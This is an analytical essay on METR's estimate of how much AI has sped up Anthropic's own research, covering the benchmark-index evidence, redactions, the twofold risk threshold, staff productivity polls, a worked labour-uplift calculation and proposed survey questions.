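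The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, and said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

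When METR included models from other developers as a check, the estimated acceleration fell noticeably, to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the early scores are too low, they exaggerate Anthropic's acceleration.

By contrast, including the newer, unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued as before. The unreleased models make that harder to believe.

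The index can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as steeply. Reasoning models first appeared during METR's baseline period, so the baseline probably mixes slow and fast progress. A later period with only reasoning models would therefore look faster even if AI had contributed nothing to the research. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its estimate that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration is based on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version.

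METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for them, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of it. Lorica notes that METR itself did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

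The exact figure matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and described it as plausible that the company had exceeded two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The plausible range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3, so no one can say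 whether it is above or below two.

The finding surprised people who study the question closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### From a factor of 12 to a factor of 2

Nearly every count of activity at Anthropic has more than doubled. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the eightfold rise in merged code from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents that staff worked with interactively were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as employees adopted new tools. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

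Some of this activity exists only because people use agents. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so people have begun to build tools to keep track of the agents. A good monitoring tool may be well worth having, but the weeks it would have taken to write by hand do not count as research time saved, since without agents there would have been nothing to monitor.

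METR has long doubted Anthropic's staff surveys. Its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, coarse questions and Anthropic's framing (METR, 2026). METR also suspects that staff answer for the tasks they do now, in which case their answers would measure uplift on new tasks.

If the staff were 12 times more productive at everything, and experiment compute had only followed its old trend, the models would improve just 2.5 to 2.9 times faster. The drop from a gain of 12 to one of 2 therefore does not imply that five-sixths of the added work is worthless. Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times faster to double overall progress, which implies that they normally supply between half and two-thirds of it, with growth in training compute supplying the rest.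 Greenblatt's formula relates labour productivity to the pace of algorithmic progress with an exponent of 0.55, so a 12-fold productivity gain would make algorithms improve 3.9 times faster. Combining this with the share implied by Cotra's estimate gives the range of 2.5 to 2.9. That is high, but METR would not have been surprised by 3.

The same steps can be reversed to calculate how much more productive labour must have become. The next table shows the results for METR's range, assuming that 80 percent of the acceleration is due to AI.

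| Overall progress | Progress in algorithms due to AI | Labour uplift needed, compute on its old trend | Labour uplift needed, compute growing in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.7 to 2.0 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| 1.9 times | 2.1 to 2.4 | 3.8 to 5.1 | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 3 times | 3.4 to 4.2 | 9.3 to 13.6 | 3.4 to 4.2 |

METR's central estimate is consistent with a labour uplift of about 4 or 5 if chips were scarce, or a little over 2 if, as Tadepalli argues, Anthropic bought them in proportion. The full range is consistent with uplifts from 1.4 to nearly 14, which include both the survey's typical gain in value and the staff's figure of 12. A range this wide is disappointing from an 11-week investigation with inside access, though that is hardly METR's fault. These figures leave out Cotra's correction for ideas getting harder to find, which would raise the labour uplift needed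 today.

Cotra describes a tenfold labour uplift as a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and think, read and talk ten times as fast. People who spend more and more of their working week reading what agents wrote are not in that position. An answer of 12 makes much more sense as the time saved on the tasks they now give to agents. The polls therefore probably overstate the gain in labour, perhaps by a factor of two or more, though the slow growth of the company's progress does not show this.

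### A worked estimate

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours in a week, 10 of them without AI and 30 with it, and the assisted work would have taken 120 hours by hand. The whole week's work would then have taken 130 hours without AI, so

Uplift on new tasks = (10 + 120) / 40 = 3.25.

Now suppose that 60 of those 120 hours are work that would not otherwise exist, and that the researcher did it in 10 of the 30 assisted hours. Leaving it out removes 60 hours from the numerator and 10 from the denominator:

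Uplift without the added work = (10 + 60) / (40 − 10) = 2.33.

The second figure excludes both the added work and the 10 hours spent on it. Leaving out those hours amounts to assuming that they were as productive as the other 30, which makes the added work worth about 23 hours of work by hand. That is reasonable for a researcher who chose well and could have spent the time on more of the usual work. If the added work was worth nothing, the 10 hours were lost and the uplift is 70/40, or 1.75. The uplift might be between 1.75 and 2.33 for someone who was waiting for chips and had little else to do.

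The 2.33 figure is also not exactly the uplift on old tasks, because the remaining work may contain 20 ablations where the researcher used to run five. To calculate the uplift on old tasks, one would need a list of what the researcher did before AI.

If experiment compute is fixed and everyone in the laboratory is like this researcher, Greenblatt's formula gives the following pace of algorithmic progress.

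| Treatment of the added work | Labour uplift | Progress, exponent 0.3 | Progress, exponent 0.55 | Progress, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted at its full 60 hours | 3.25 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Left out, with its 10 hours | 2.33 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Worth nothing | 1.75 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

At Greenblatt's preferred exponent, progress is about 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast, depending on whether the estimate includes the added work. That choice changes the labour uplift by 39 percent but progress by only 20 percent, because a fixed stock of chips reduces the effect of any difference in labour.

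This figure also covers only progress in algorithms. If algorithms supply half to two-thirds of the improvement in models, the models improve about 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, which is below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. The researcher in the example would need a larger uplift or more chips to match that estimate.

The 120 hours is the least reliable number in the calculation, because the model that METR used to judge transcripts was often wrong by a factor of two. If the assisted work would really have taken 60 hours by hand, uplift on new tasks is 1.75 and progress is 1.4 times as fast. If it would have taken 240 hours, the figures are 6.25 and 2.7. An error of that size changes the estimates far more than wrongly counting every Cadillac task in the week would, though much of the debate about added work concerns this smaller problem.

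### What a survey should ask

A laboratory could replace most of these assumptions with answers from its own staff. Anthropic's questionnaire from 2025 covered the share of work that would not otherwise have happened, but in broad bands and without asking for hours. The following questions would narrow the range much more:

1. How many hours did you work last week, how many of them with AI, and how many of those did you spend reading, checking and correcting its output?
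2. How long would the assisted work have taken you by hand? (Answer for yourself, not for an average engineer.)
3. Which parts of it would you or a colleague have done this month without AI, which would have come later, and which would never have happened?
4. For the parts that would never have happened, how many hours did you spend, and how many would they have taken by hand?
5. If you had lost those parts, how many extra hours on your other work, still using AI, would have made up for it?
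6. How long would you have needed without AI to produce something as valuable as last month's work?
7. Here is a list of what you did in a typical month before you used agents. How long would it take you now?
8. How long did your experiments wait for chips, and what would you have run if you had had twice as many?

The first four questions supply every number in the worked estimate except the exponent. The fifth determines what the added work was worth. In the example, an answer of 10 hours gives the uplift of 2.33, zero gives 1.75, and 15 gives about 2.6. The sixth asks directly for uplift in value and the seventh for uplift on old tasks, so the answers can be checked against each other. If someone's uplift in value exceeds their uplift on new tasks, either they misunderstood a question or one of the assumptions behind the limits has failed. The last question helps show whether faster labour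 can turn into faster progress.

The seventh works only if the list comes from old calendars and task records. People who have used agents for a year may not remember what they used to do, and will tend to list the kind of work they do now instead.

Who answers the survey also matters. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity inside the company, because they may judge a colleague's contribution more soberly than the colleague would. Redwood Research would prefer employees who understand exactly how the notions of uplift differ, even if that makes the sample biased. Both are better than another emoji poll, though a manager who has just approved a large budget for AI tools is unlikely to be neutral. METR also wants to survey the same people again later, to compare their forecasts with what they then report. Many participants complained that its long questionnaire was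 tiring, so it would be better for a laboratory to spread the eight questions over several weeks.

The most convincing addition would be a question whose answers have real consequences. METR suggests asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, and then taking it away from some of them. It also suggests asking employers a similar question, since they have more reason than their staff to know what the lost work was worth. A laboratory that tried this would also see which tasks people kept doing by hand and which they dropped.
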